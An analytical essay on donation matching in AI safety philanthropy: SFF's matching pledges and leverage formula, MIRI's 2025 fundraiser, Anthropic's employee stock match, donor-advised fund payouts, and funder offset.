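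These rules don't mention matches, so applying them takes judgment. Many people take "double your donation" literally, judging by Kuhn's survey. A charity that makes this claim should have evidence that the matcher's money depends on donors, and should tell donors if the matcher has already promised to pay regardless. A charity could answer that "matched" means only that someone else is giving the same amount, but a donor who reads "double" would have good reason to disagree.

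Stating a match's terms removes much of the problem. Kuhn advised matchers to explain where unclaimed money will go. Giving Multiplier's *Transparency in Donation Matching* says that the site gives any matching funds left unused after 12 months to its recommended charities, though this has never happened. It also advises people not to use the site if they would have given the whole sum to a recommended charity anyway. Kaufman, who once raised money through an employer's match while telling people that it was illusory, takes a milder view of matches that others set up. His *Participating in Donation Matching* describes a match as a way of inviting others to join in, and asks only that fundraisers answer honestly if asked whether the money would have gone to charity anyway.

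For a donor who cares about AI safety as a whole, the most useful thing organizers can state about a match is where unclaimed money would go, as AI Safety Camp did in its appeal.

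## Matching campaigns for AI safety groups

AI safety groups used matches well before 2025. MIRI ran several in the 2010s, and in 2018 it was one of the charities in the Double Up Drive, a year-end match funded by professional poker players. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered to give the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 it received from others. The fund makes grants to many AI safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy was already supporting it.

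Each of those was a single offer with its own terms. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made matching part of its grant process, and 29 groups received offers, which the fund calls matching pledges, under one set of published rules.

### How a group gets a pledge

In 2025, twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn, the round's only funder, similarly estimated how far to defer to each Recommender. Software turned both sets of estimates into a proposed grant for every applicant, and Tallinn could then adjust the results.

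A group that wants a pledge names four terms in its application:

- the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each $1 of outside donations;
- a baseline, the amount it wants as an ordinary grant before any match begins;
- a target for outside donations;
- a deadline at the end of one of the next four quarters.

The target multiplied by the rate gives the largest possible pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund illustrates the rules with an imaginary Beta Institute, which asks for a baseline of $35,000 and a match of $2 for each $1 on up to $50,000 of donations. Its pledge can therefore be at most $100,000, and what it gets depends on how much the process recommends:

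| Total recommended | Ordinary grant | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

The baseline protects the first dollars. Once the pledge reaches its maximum, any further money comes as an ordinary grant again.

### Why groups ask for conditional money

Groups accept the risk that a pledge will go unclaimed partly because SFF's software favors applicants who ask for matching pledges. Suppose the Recommenders value every dollar to a group, Gamma, equally, and Gamma wants its whole grant as a dollar-for-dollar match.

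1. The software divides the money as if nobody had asked for a match. Gamma gets $100,000.
2. It works out the value of that grant, which is $100,000 worth of good.
3. It works out the expected value of the same sum as a pledge, including the outside donations it attributes to the pledge. If it expects Gamma to claim everything, the total is $200,000.
4. It divides the second value by the first to get a "leverage multiplier", here 2.
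5. It multiplies the Recommenders' estimates for Gamma by 2.
6. It divides the money again using the new estimates.

If c is the share of the pledge that the group will probably claim, and every dollar is equally valuable, then:

leverage multiplier = c × (1 + 1 / m)

A lower matching rate produces a higher multiplier, because the group must raise more outside money to claim the same pledge. In practice the multipliers are smaller than this formula implies, because Recommenders usually value a group's later dollars less than its earlier ones.

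A $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more good than a $100,000 grant, as the fund argues, only if the second $100,000 would not have arrived anyway. Karlan and List's results imply that only about 16 cents of each dollar given under a match is new. If n is the share of matched donations that is new, the formula becomes c × (1 + n / m). This table assumes that groups claim their pledges in full and, for simplicity, that n is the same at every rate.

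| Match for each $1 donated | Multiplier if all outside money is new | Multiplier if 16% is new |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 5.00 | 1.64 |
| $1 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| $4 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

SFF has not published the share of outside money that its software credits to a pledge. If the software credits all of that money, a group that asks for a $1 match gets nearly twice the weight that the experiments would justify. With a fixed budget, every dollar the multiplier adds to one group's award comes out of another's, so this step adds no money to the field.

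### The 2025 pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, including $8.83 million in 29 new pledges. The total also included $0.88 million in Speculation Grants (quick awards made while a round is still under way) that the fund then made conditional on matching. Together, the pledges and these grants make up 28 percent of the total.

| Match for each $1 donated | Groups | Pledged, $ million | Outside donations needed to claim it all, $ million |
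|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 4 | 2.27 | 9.09 |
| $0.75 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| $1 | 22 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| $1.50 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| $3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Total | 29 | 8.83 | 15.44 |

Most groups chose the rate that SFF calls the default. Four chose the lowest rate, and so the highest multiplier: the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. These four account for well over half of the outside money that the program requires.

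A low matching rate suits a group that already expects large gifts. FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million from outside donors by September 30, 2026, to claim its $719,000. Foundations and other large philanthropists count as outside donors, and in 2025 FAR.AI secured commitments worth more than ten times the required amount. One ordinary grant could have been enough for FAR.AI to claim the full match, unless it excluded its main supporters or their money arrived before the pledge. The match would then have rewarded FAR.AI for outside money it was going to receive anyway.

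### Which donations count

Several of SFF's rules favor new money. Donations from the fund itself, from Tallinn, or from any organization he finances do not count, so he does not match his own money. Donations that arrive before the fund announces the pledge don't count either, even if they arrive after the group applied. An applicant can also exclude particular donors, which SFF suggests for a group that has a regular large funder and wants to use the match to find others. This is the best protection in the rules against relabeling, because the group has to raise money from other donors to claim the match. But it is optional, and it makes the pledge harder to claim.

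Other rules favor donations that were coming anyway, since gifts already promised and gifts from people unaware of the match both count. The timing rules also encourage groups and donors to shift payments. A group that has applied for a pledge does better if its supporters wait until the announcement to give. Once the match is open, a donor who has promised money over several years can have next year's installment matched by paying it before the deadline. In both cases, the match changes when the group receives the donations but not their total over two years.

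After each quarter, a group sends copies of its donor acknowledgments to SFF, which verifies them before Tallinn pays. A group doesn't have to reach its target, but it must claim at least $10,000 of matching money in a quarter. That takes $10,000 in donations if the match is $1 per $1 donated, or $40,000 if it is $0.25 per $1.

These checks take donors some effort. AI Safety Camp asked people who gave through the funding platform Manifund to email it a receipt and agree that SFF could contact them. When the camp published that request, $50,000 of its $110,000 pledge was still unclaimed. Many donors in Eckel and Grossman's study left a simple tick box blank, so some of the camp's donors probably skipped the email too.

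The pledges do not bind Tallinn, and their terms can change. SFF listed the pledge for Lightcone Infrastructure as $500,000 at $0.25 for each $1. When Lightcone opened its fundraiser, it advertised $0.125 for each $1 on up to $2.6 million of donations, for a maximum match of $325,000. At that rate a donor pays about $0.89 for each dollar Lightcone receives. The donors Eckel and Grossman studied might not have noticed so small a discount.

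Lightcone also told readers that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised, just above that threshold and far below the $2.6 million at which the match would run out. At the total raised, another $1 still drew 12.5 cents from Tallinn, so the match was genuine for each donor. But supporters who feared a shutdown had a much stronger reason to give than a 12.5 percent bonus, so the total is weak evidence of what the match achieved.

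### What Tallinn would have done with the money

MIRI's pledge drew the most public discussion. Partway through December 2025, *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* projected from the campaign's pace so far that it would raise $368,000 by the deadline, leaving more than $1.2 million of the match unclaimed. Others asked whether a donation could still change how much the fund gave.

A part-time employee of SFF replied that the matching funds were meant to be counterfactual and were "pretty counterfactual". Any money MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn. The employee was less sure what SFF would have given MIRI if it had not asked for a match, and personally guessed "less, but not a lot less". The gap would probably grow in later rounds, because the fund wants to reward applicants who ask for a match. The employee also expected a failed campaign to make SFF less keen to fund MIRI in future,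 though by an unknown amount.

The return of unclaimed money mattered to a donor deciding whether to give in December. But the effect of the match as a whole depends on how large an ordinary grant MIRI would otherwise have received, and the employee guessed it would have been most of the $1.6 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives some support to this guess. It reports simulations of what each group would have received from a larger budget. With another $5 million, a 15 percent increase in the budget, MIRI would have gained $30,000, or 2 percent. With another $15 million, it would have gained $160,000, or 10 percent. METR, starting from $548,000, would have gained $220,000 and $1.21 million respectively. The Recommenders who backed MIRI evidently thought it should have about $1.6 million and saw little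 value in giving it more. If their estimates of the value of additional money also fall that steeply just below $1.6 million, removing the extra weight for matching would have cut the grant only a little, but the simulations cover only larger grants.

How much a claimed pledge adds to AI safety funding depends on where Tallinn's money would otherwise go, and most of his grants through SFF go to AI safety. In the 2025 round, four groups that work on biology and longevity (SecureDNA, SecureBio, Ovelle Bio and the Vitalism Charity Project) together received about $3.1 million, or 9 percent of the total.

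That share may rise, because the more Tallinn gives to other causes, the more money a claimed pledge can move from those causes to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the matching pledges for 2026. It said it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with about 30 percent for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to announce its main recommendations in September 2026 and the rest by the end of November.

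Tallinn might also give more in total because of the pledges. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with the 2025 round added, are a poor test of this:

| Year | Distributed through SFF's grant rounds, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.9, of which 9.7 depends on matching |

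The fund's yearly totals vary too much to show whether Tallinn added the pledges to what he would have given anyway. Without the conditional money, the 2025 total is $25.2 million, close to the 2024 total. But the fund distributed $42.3 million in 2023 without any pledges, and its total has changed by $10 million or more in each of the last three years. The fund's estimates can't be used to work out what he would have spent either, because the 2025 round went well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and earlier rounds often exceeded theirs too.

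### MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI (2025) planned to reach its $6 million goal with $4.4 million from donors and the rest from the match. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and wanted $16 million, enough for two years.

Donors gave MIRI $1,802,437. SFF had recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, made up of a $1,392,000 pledge and a $215,000 Speculation Grant, and MIRI treated all of it as conditional on donations. MIRI had therefore asked for little or no baseline funding, and it could have lost nearly the whole award if the campaign had failed.

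| MIRI's donors | Number | Share of money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had given before | 155 | 62% | about $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | about $3,500 |
| All | about 350 | 100% | about $5,100 |

About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, so these donors are very different from those in Karlan and List's study, whose average gift was about $45.

Bringing in new supporters is one of SFF's stated goals, but the match may not be what attracted many of the 195 new donors. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and its leaders had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a few months earlier. The book may explain much of that 38 percent, since people who discovered MIRI through it and gave in December would count as new donors whether or not the match influenced them.

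MIRI received $514,853 from December 1 to 24, or about $21,000 a day. In the last seven days of the year it received $1,287,584, or about $184,000 a day, including $582,427 on December 31. MIRI says many donors rallied at the end to secure the full match.

Some of that rush would have happened anyway. American donors who want a tax deduction for 2025 have to give by December 31, and charities of all kinds receive a large share of their donations in the last days of the year. MIRI's match also expired on December 31, so we can't tell from its records how much of the rush each deadline caused. Seven of the 29 pledges expired on March 31, 2026, and another seven on June 30, dates with no tax significance for most American donors. A surge in gifts to those groups just before their deadlines would be much better evidence that a match creates urgency.

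MIRI's fundraising total suggests that donors were responding to the match. Its first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount needed to claim the full pledge. The goal for donors was $4.4 million, so the goal doesn't explain why gifts stopped near $1.6 million. Donations to GiveDirectly in 2014 similarly ended within 0.4 percent of Good Ventures' matching cap. One way this can happen appears in Mueller's thread, where the prospect of losing the match led a participant to publicize the fundraiser and give about $1,000.

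The final count was about $0.2 million higher because MIRI later added checks mailed before the deadline, employer matching and grants from donor-advised funds, some of which arrived in early 2026. Under SFF's default rules, money that arrives after the deadline doesn't qualify. MIRI may therefore have cleared the cap by much less than $0.2 million, and some donations made in the last hours may have led the fund to give MIRI more.

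MIRI made the same public offer to everyone, so there is no comparison group. A randomized test within a campaign this small would also have had trouble finding an effect. Suppose MIRI had offered the match to a random half of its audience, and the match had raised the number of donors by 22 percent, as in Karlan and List's mailing. With 350 donors in total, the test would have had slightly less than an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. Detecting a change in dollars would be harder, because a few dozen large gifts dominate the total. A convincing test would need several groups to pool their lists, or SFF to decide by lottery which applicants get a pledge and which get an ordinary grant.

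### How much the match added to MIRI

Without a test, the best available method is to set limits using stated assumptions. If the match raised donations by 19 percent, as in Karlan and List's study, it drew an extra $0.29 million from MIRI's donors. If SFF would have granted 80 percent of its money without the match, which is one reading of "not a lot less", the match added the other 20 percent, or $0.32 million. Together, these come to $0.61 million, or 18 percent of the $3.4 million that MIRI reported.

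But those two assumptions don't fit together well, because the 19 percent comes from a comparison with no large gift. If SFF had granted MIRI $1.29 million outright, MIRI could have announced that grant as a lead gift. At the Munich opera's ratio, its donors would then have given about $2.17 million, so the match cost MIRI $0.37 million in donations, which cancels the whole gain from the fund.

| If there had been no match | Change in donors' gifts, $ million | Change in SFF's money, $ million | MIRI's gain, $ million |
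|---|---|---|---|
| SFF grants 80% outright, and MIRI announces it as a lead gift | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.04 |
| SFF and donors give exactly the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFF grants 80% outright, and donors hear nothing about it | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.61 |
| SFF grants nothing | +0.29 | +1.61 | +1.89 |
| SFF grants nothing, and donors respond at the top of Karlan and List's range | +0.51 | +1.61 | +2.11 |

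The gains in the last column come from unrounded figures. The last two rows are hard to believe given the employee's guess. The second row holds only if nobody responded to the match, which is unlikely given the count near $1.6 million. That leaves the first and third rows, a range from about zero to $0.6 million.

The lead-gift row relies on the opera's uncertain result. The opera also had nothing like MIRI's last week, when supporters could see a gap and a deadline for closing it. An outright grant would have given them neither, so the true figure is probably closer to the third row, at perhaps $0.3 million to $0.6 million, or 9% to 18% of MIRI's total.

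### How much the match added to the field

AI safety as a whole gains less than MIRI does, because some of MIRI's extra money would otherwise have gone to similar groups. Estimating the field's gain from the table above requires two more assumptions. The first is that donors offset half of any change in their gifts to MIRI by changing their gifts to other AI safety groups. Half is the midpoint of the earlier range of a third to two thirds. The second is that a tenth of any money MIRI did not get from Tallinn would have left the field, close to the 9 percent of the 2025 round that went to biology and longevity.

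| If there had been no match | MIRI's gain, $ million | The field's gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| SFF grants 80% outright, and MIRI announces it as a lead gift | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| SFF and donors give exactly the same | 0 | 0 |
| SFF grants 80% outright, and donors hear nothing about it | +0.61 | +0.18 |
| SFF grants nothing | +1.89 | +0.30 |
| SFF grants nothing, and donors respond at the top of Karlan and List's range | +2.11 | +0.41 |

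Even in the last row, the field gains only 12 percent of MIRI's $3.4 million. In the third row it gains about 5 percent, and four fifths of that comes from donors. Most of the public discussion was about whether SFF would have funded MIRI anyway. The answer makes a difference of $1.3 million to MIRI but only $0.13 million to the field.

The estimate depends most on where Tallinn's money would otherwise have gone. SFF's 2026 budget suggests that 30 percent of it would have left the field, which would raise the third row from $0.18 million to $0.24 million and the fourth from $0.30 million to $0.63 million. If Tallinn would have kept the unclaimed money permanently, the field's gain in the fourth row would be $1.75 million.

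### The gifts that followed

MIRI reports that its reserves have roughly tripled with the anonymous donor's $2.9 million and Moskovitz's $10 million, which followed in early 2026. Both gifts are larger than the match, so how much they depended on it matters more than anything in the tables.

By MIRI's first count, the campaign was about $2.8 million short, so the anonymous donor probably chose the size of the gift to fill the gap. If so, each additional $1 from a December supporter reduced the gap by $2 while the match was open, because SFF matched it with another $1. MIRI would have ended up with about $6 million whatever the match achieved, and the $0.61 million gain in the third row would have been money saved by the anonymous donor. The field would still benefit if the donor gave the savings to another AI safety group.

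The donor may instead have been responding to December's success. If the campaign had raised only the $368,000 that Mueller extrapolated, the gap would have been more than $5 million, and the donor might have been unwilling to fill it.

It is even harder to tell whether the match affected Moskovitz's gift, because MIRI doesn't connect the gift to the fundraiser. The match may have had no effect on it, but if the campaign's success made the gift 6 percent larger, that would add another $0.6 million, as much as the match added to MIRI in the third row.

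## Employer matching at AI companies

In an employer match, a company adds to what its employees give to charities they choose. Any matching money an employee doesn't claim stays with the company's shareholders, who have no particular reason to fund AI safety groups. By contrast, much of the money MIRI's supporters claimed from Tallinn would probably have gone to such groups anyway.

Each employee also has her own matching limit, which her colleagues can't use up, whereas campaign donors can rarely tell whether other people will fill the match without them. If the company offers $3 for each $1, a $1 gift below that limit sends about $4 to the charity, so each dollar the charity receives costs the employee about $0.25, as advertised. The money is therefore mostly new to charity, but it is new to AI safety only if the employee picks an AI safety group.

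### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matches employees' gifts of its stock. Its job listings used to offer $3 for each $1 on up to half of an employee's equity. Later listings cut this to $1 for each $1 on up to a quarter, and people who joined on the old terms appear to have kept them. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, confirmed the two rates from plan documents that Anthropic filed before going public, and reported that about half of the staff take part. The match is separate from the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity and from the company's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 percent of its shares.

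The new terms are much less generous. Under the old terms, an employee with $10 million of stock could give $5 million and the company would add $15 million. A newer employee with the same amount of stock can give $2.5 million and the company will add $2.5 million, a sixth as much as before.

Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these as non-voting shares that generally become ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity that receives them has no vote in the company but does not lose money as a result.

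Paying in stock uses none of the company's cash. The Information reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (October 2026) that the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for its charitable giving. Existing shareholders bear this cost because each share the company gives to charity reduces their percentage ownership.

A few of those shareholders already planned to give their stock away. The founders' pledge covers about 7 percent of the company at the listing price, so if they honor it, roughly 7 cents of each matching dollar comes out of stock already meant for charity. Some of the cost also falls on the stake that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early, moved to a nonprofit in 2025. Most of the rest would probably have stayed in private hands. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts giving by the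 wealthy at about 1 or 1.5 percent a year.

The match is also a form of pay, since Anthropic advertised it to recruits. Without it, the company might have offered larger equity grants to hire the same people, and those employees might have given some of that equity to charity. In that case, some of the matching money would have gone to charity anyway, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

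### What the stock is worth

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. That is an average match of $2.30 for each $1 pledged. If every pledge earns one of the two rates, about 65 percent of the pledged stock earns the higher one.

Both sums move with the share price. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on November 18, 2026. They opened the next day at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23.

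| Share price | Employees' pledges, $ billion | Company's match, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade, November 19) | 27.0 | 62.2 | 89.2 |
| $97.17 (close, November 19) | 23.5 | 54.2 | 77.7 |
| $95.00 (TechCrunch's estimate) | 23.0 | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| $87.64 (close, November 23) | 21.2 | 48.9 | 70.1 |
| $83.00 (listing price) | 20.1 | 46.3 | 66.4 |

Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price adds or removes $0.8 billion, which is more than the roughly $566 million that Manifund counted from the main AI safety funders in 2025. No campaign in this field comes near these sums. MIRI's whole December fundraiser, including the match, would equal a change of less than half a cent in the share price.

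Hardly any of this money is available yet. Most holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, which means until mid-May 2027 at the latest. The restriction could end earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either.

### What employees would have given anyway

The company's $53 billion in matching money exists only because employees pledged, but some of the employees' own $23 billion would have gone to charity without a match. The size of that share matters most for newer staff. The table shows two hypothetical employees, each with $10 million of stock, who give exactly as much as the company will match.

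| What the employee would have given without a match | New money for charity, longer-serving employee, $ million | New money for charity, newer employee, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +20.0 | +5.0 |
| A tenth of the stock ($1.0 million) | +19.0 | +4.0 |
| A quarter ($2.5 million) | +17.5 | +2.5 |
| Half ($5.0 million) | +15.0 | 0 |
| All of it ($10.0 million) | +10.0 | −5.0 |

Under the old terms, the match doubles what charities get even from an employee who would have given away all her stock. Under the new terms, it can add nothing. A newer employee who would have given half of her stock, worth $5 million, might give only a quarter because the company's match would bring the total back to $5 million. An altruist has this reason to cut her gift under a match, and the amount of money is large enough here that she may well notice. If she still gives half, which is past the limit,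 the match adds its full $2.5 million.

Nobody has measured what Anthropic's staff would have done without matching, and none of the field experiments is a good guide. They tested letters that drew gifts of tens of dollars, while Anthropic pledges would average about $8.7 million per person if they all came from half of its 5,300 current employees.

Some facts suggest that the match did change what people gave. Employees on the old terms could pledge when they joined, before anyone knew what the stock would be worth, and promising half of an uncertain sum is easier than giving away half of a fortune. Half is also far more than the tenth of income in the Giving What We Can pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and two colleagues have signed that pledge.

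However, half of the staff did not accept the offer. Those who did are presumably the more generous half, and many of them would have given something anyway.

About 94 percent of TechCrunch's $76 billion is new to charity if participants would have given a fifth as much without the match, and 70 percent is new if they would have given just as much. The share falls below 70 percent only if many participants would have given more than they pledged, so it is probably between 70 and 94 percent. By comparison, the match in MIRI's campaign probably accounted for 9 to 18 percent of what MIRI raised.

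### How much goes to AI safety groups

Anthropic has not published where its employees' gifts go, and no outside count exists. Write P for the stock employees have pledged, M for the company's match and G for what employees would have given without it. If a is the share of matched money that AI safety groups eventually receive, and b is the share of G that they would have received, then:

new money for AI safety = a × (P + M) − b × G

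If employees would have given the same amount, split the same way, without a match, the formula reduces to a × M. At the November 23 price, the field gains $4.9 billion if AI safety groups get 10 percent. If they get 1 percent, it gains $0.49 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, spent on AI safety in 2025. This is a single sum, not a yearly one, but the match would matter to the field unless the share were very small.

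The evidence on that share is thin. Transformer, a news site about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, but only a tiny part of Anthropic's staff. Transformer also reported that Anthropic employees had given a total of $401,250 to four politicians who support AI safety regulation. People who choose to work at a company founded on concern about AI may well want to fund work on AI's risks.

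But donors who care about effectiveness often give to causes other than AI safety. Employees who rely on GiveWell's advice will mostly fund malaria drugs, bednets and vaccines. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and animal welfare groups hope to receive some of it too.

The terms of the match also favor some AI safety groups over others. Only gifts to registered charities qualify, so the company doesn't match gifts to political campaigns or to the lobbying organizations that American tax law treats separately. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 to a research charity, the charity receives $4, while a lobbying group would receive only the $1. This gives an employee who thinks the two do equally good work a strong reason to switch to the charity.

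If the lobbying group is a nonprofit working on AI safety, part of the research charity's gain is money the field would have received anyway. Suppose an employee would have given such a group $100,000 but gives it to a research charity instead. With the match, the charity receives $400,000, but the field gains $300,000. Anthropic also funds advocacy outside the match, with $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

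### When the money leaves donor-advised funds

Much of the matched stock will go first into donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax deduction now and let them make grants later. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. These accounts have no required yearly payout, so an employee can fulfill her pledge without any working charity receiving money.

Fortune (2026) put the money waiting for charity at over $300 billion. It warned that for people with new stock, "later" can mean a year, twelve years or never, and that the system favors never giving. Adam Nash, chief executive of the account provider Daffy, expects young people who work in AI to give faster than earlier generations did because they can already see AI's effects. Providers make money from these accounts, so their predictions deserve some discount.

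Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also thinks the sense of danger around AI should speed up giving, but he finds that few technology executives have given away their fortunes. Forecasts also depend on how quickly donors will give. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Asterisk objects that she assumed donors would pay out about 10 percent a year, a rate the wealthy have rarely approached.

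The payout rate matters as much as the share that goes to AI safety. This table applies two payout rates to the $70.1 billion of pledges and matches, valued at the November 23 price, for the first full year after employees can move their stock. It assumes that the full amount passes through such accounts.

| Share going to AI safety groups | Accounts pay out 5% a year | Accounts pay out 25% a year |
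|---|---|---|
| 1% | $35 million | $175 million |
| 10% | $350 million | $1.75 billion |
| 30% | $1.05 billion | $5.3 billion |

The largest figure is 150 times the smallest. In the top left corner, the match amounts to a new funder smaller than the Survival and Flourishing Fund was in 2023. In the bottom right, one company's staff would supply more than nine times what the main funders gave in 2025, and AI safety groups could hardly spend the money that fast. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that deploying charitable money is hard and "not an automatic step".

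The gain remains even if the money is paid out slowly, because an employee can't take it back once it is in the account, and the balance may grow in the meantime. But many people in this field expect the next few years to decide how AI development turns out, so they would much rather see a grant in 2027 than one in 2040. An employee who opens an account may also feel that she has given enough and stop, which could lower what charities receive in the years just after the match.

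### Who will take the money

Some of the best-known AI safety groups can't accept this money freely because they judge the companies it comes from. METR, which tests new models, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said its restrictions have been much tighter in practice, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

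An employee's matched gift is hard to classify under a rule like METR's. The written rule would allow a gift from the salary of an engineer with no connection to METR, because she is neither a company nor an executive. But under the old terms, the company supplies three quarters of a matched gift, and METR would have to decide whether that counts as company money. If the gift passes through a donor-advised fund, its origin is also harder to see.

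Policies vary among other groups. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from these companies' staff when Transformer asked. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, refuses contributions from the companies and, for now, from their employees.

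These choices could conflict with Anthropic's safety rules. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell cofounder who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, pointed out that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. A group that depends on gifts of Anthropic stock, or expects them, benefits when the share price rises, even if no donor asks it for anything.

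One commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted that industry donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favor charities that suit their interests. The commenter added that groups accepting the money could come to look like a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that groups opposed to the AI race, such as PauseAI and MIRI, would receive little.

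Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He doubts that the companies can resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable to someone. But he trusts the employees to honor most of their pledges, and he would be very enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving an industry they understand.

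Another reply is that the field already depends on one source. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that AI safety funding is concentrated in its hands and has asked for more donors to correct its blind spots. Thousands of employees choosing separately where to give would help correct them. The benefit shrinks if employees let Coefficient Giving choose for them, and it invites gifts from people who can give more than $250,000 a year.

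I find the worry more convincing for groups that test or audit Anthropic than for the rest. A training program doesn't judge the company, so an engineer's donation can't compromise its judgment. If METR refuses a donation and the engineer gives the money to another AI safety group, the field loses nothing. But such refusals mean that the match can do least for the groups whose independence matters most, and that those groups will still need funders with no stake in the companies they examine.

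## How other large funders respond, and how they built the field

Groups that turn down Anthropic money will go on relying on other large funders, whose grants can depend on what everyone else gives. Suppose one of these funders decides that a group needs $2.0 million next year and plans to pay whatever other donors don't. A supporter who gives the group $1,000 then leaves its budget unchanged and saves the funder $1,000. Funder offset is a cut that a large funder makes to a group's grant because others have given to it. The offset rate is the size of the cut for each $1 given:

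group's net gain = gift × (1 − offset rate)

The field loses less than the group does if the funder spends its savings on other AI safety groups. The last column below assumes that half of the savings stay in the field and the rest go to other causes.

| Offset rate | The group gains from a $100 gift | The large funder saves | The field gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | $75 |
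| 90% | $10 | $90 | $55 |

A large funder can offset the matcher's money as well as the donor's. If it offsets all outside money at rate r, the price of getting one more dollar to the group becomes:

p = 1 / ((1 + m) × (1 − r))

With a match of $1 for each $1, an offset rate of 50 percent means the donor pays $1 for each extra dollar the group receives, the same as for an ordinary gift that nobody offsets. At 90 percent, the donor pays $5. Less generous matches lose their advantage at lower offset rates. A match of $0.25 for each $1 loses it at 20 percent.

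### Waiting for someone else to pay

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she has a reason to give nothing and support something else. The same is true for Bob if he learns Alice's plans, so both do better by hiding their intentions and waiting. GiveWell's ideal solution was for the two to be honest and pay half each.

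The problem was pressing for GiveWell because it advised both Good Ventures and thousands of individuals, and Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all the individuals combined. As in the previous year, the foundation announced its grants before the giving season instead of topping charities up afterward, so that individuals could still affect how much each charity received. Some offset remained because GiveWell had taken expected donations into account, and a charity that raised more one year could receive a smaller grant the next. GiveWell thought this effect was weak, partly because it couldn't predict donations well and usually recommended grants in round numbers.

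In a harder case, a donor told GiveWell privately about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully offset the gift by recommending $1 million less from others, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until January, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million, which offset 50 percent of the gift. One reader preferred to weight the compromise by how much each side was giving, which would have offset 78 percent and left SCI only about $220,000 better off.

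AI safety funders have run into the same difficulty. In early 2023, an anonymous group was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) when it received $200,000 through SFF. Open Philanthropy then offered the group its lower budget figure minus $200,000. Open Philanthropy broke no promise, since it had not yet committed to a grant, but the group objected that SFF's money had freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's priorities rather than SFF's. An Open Philanthropy employee could not identify the case, but agreed that a grantmaker should not fully offset another funder's money after committing to a grant.

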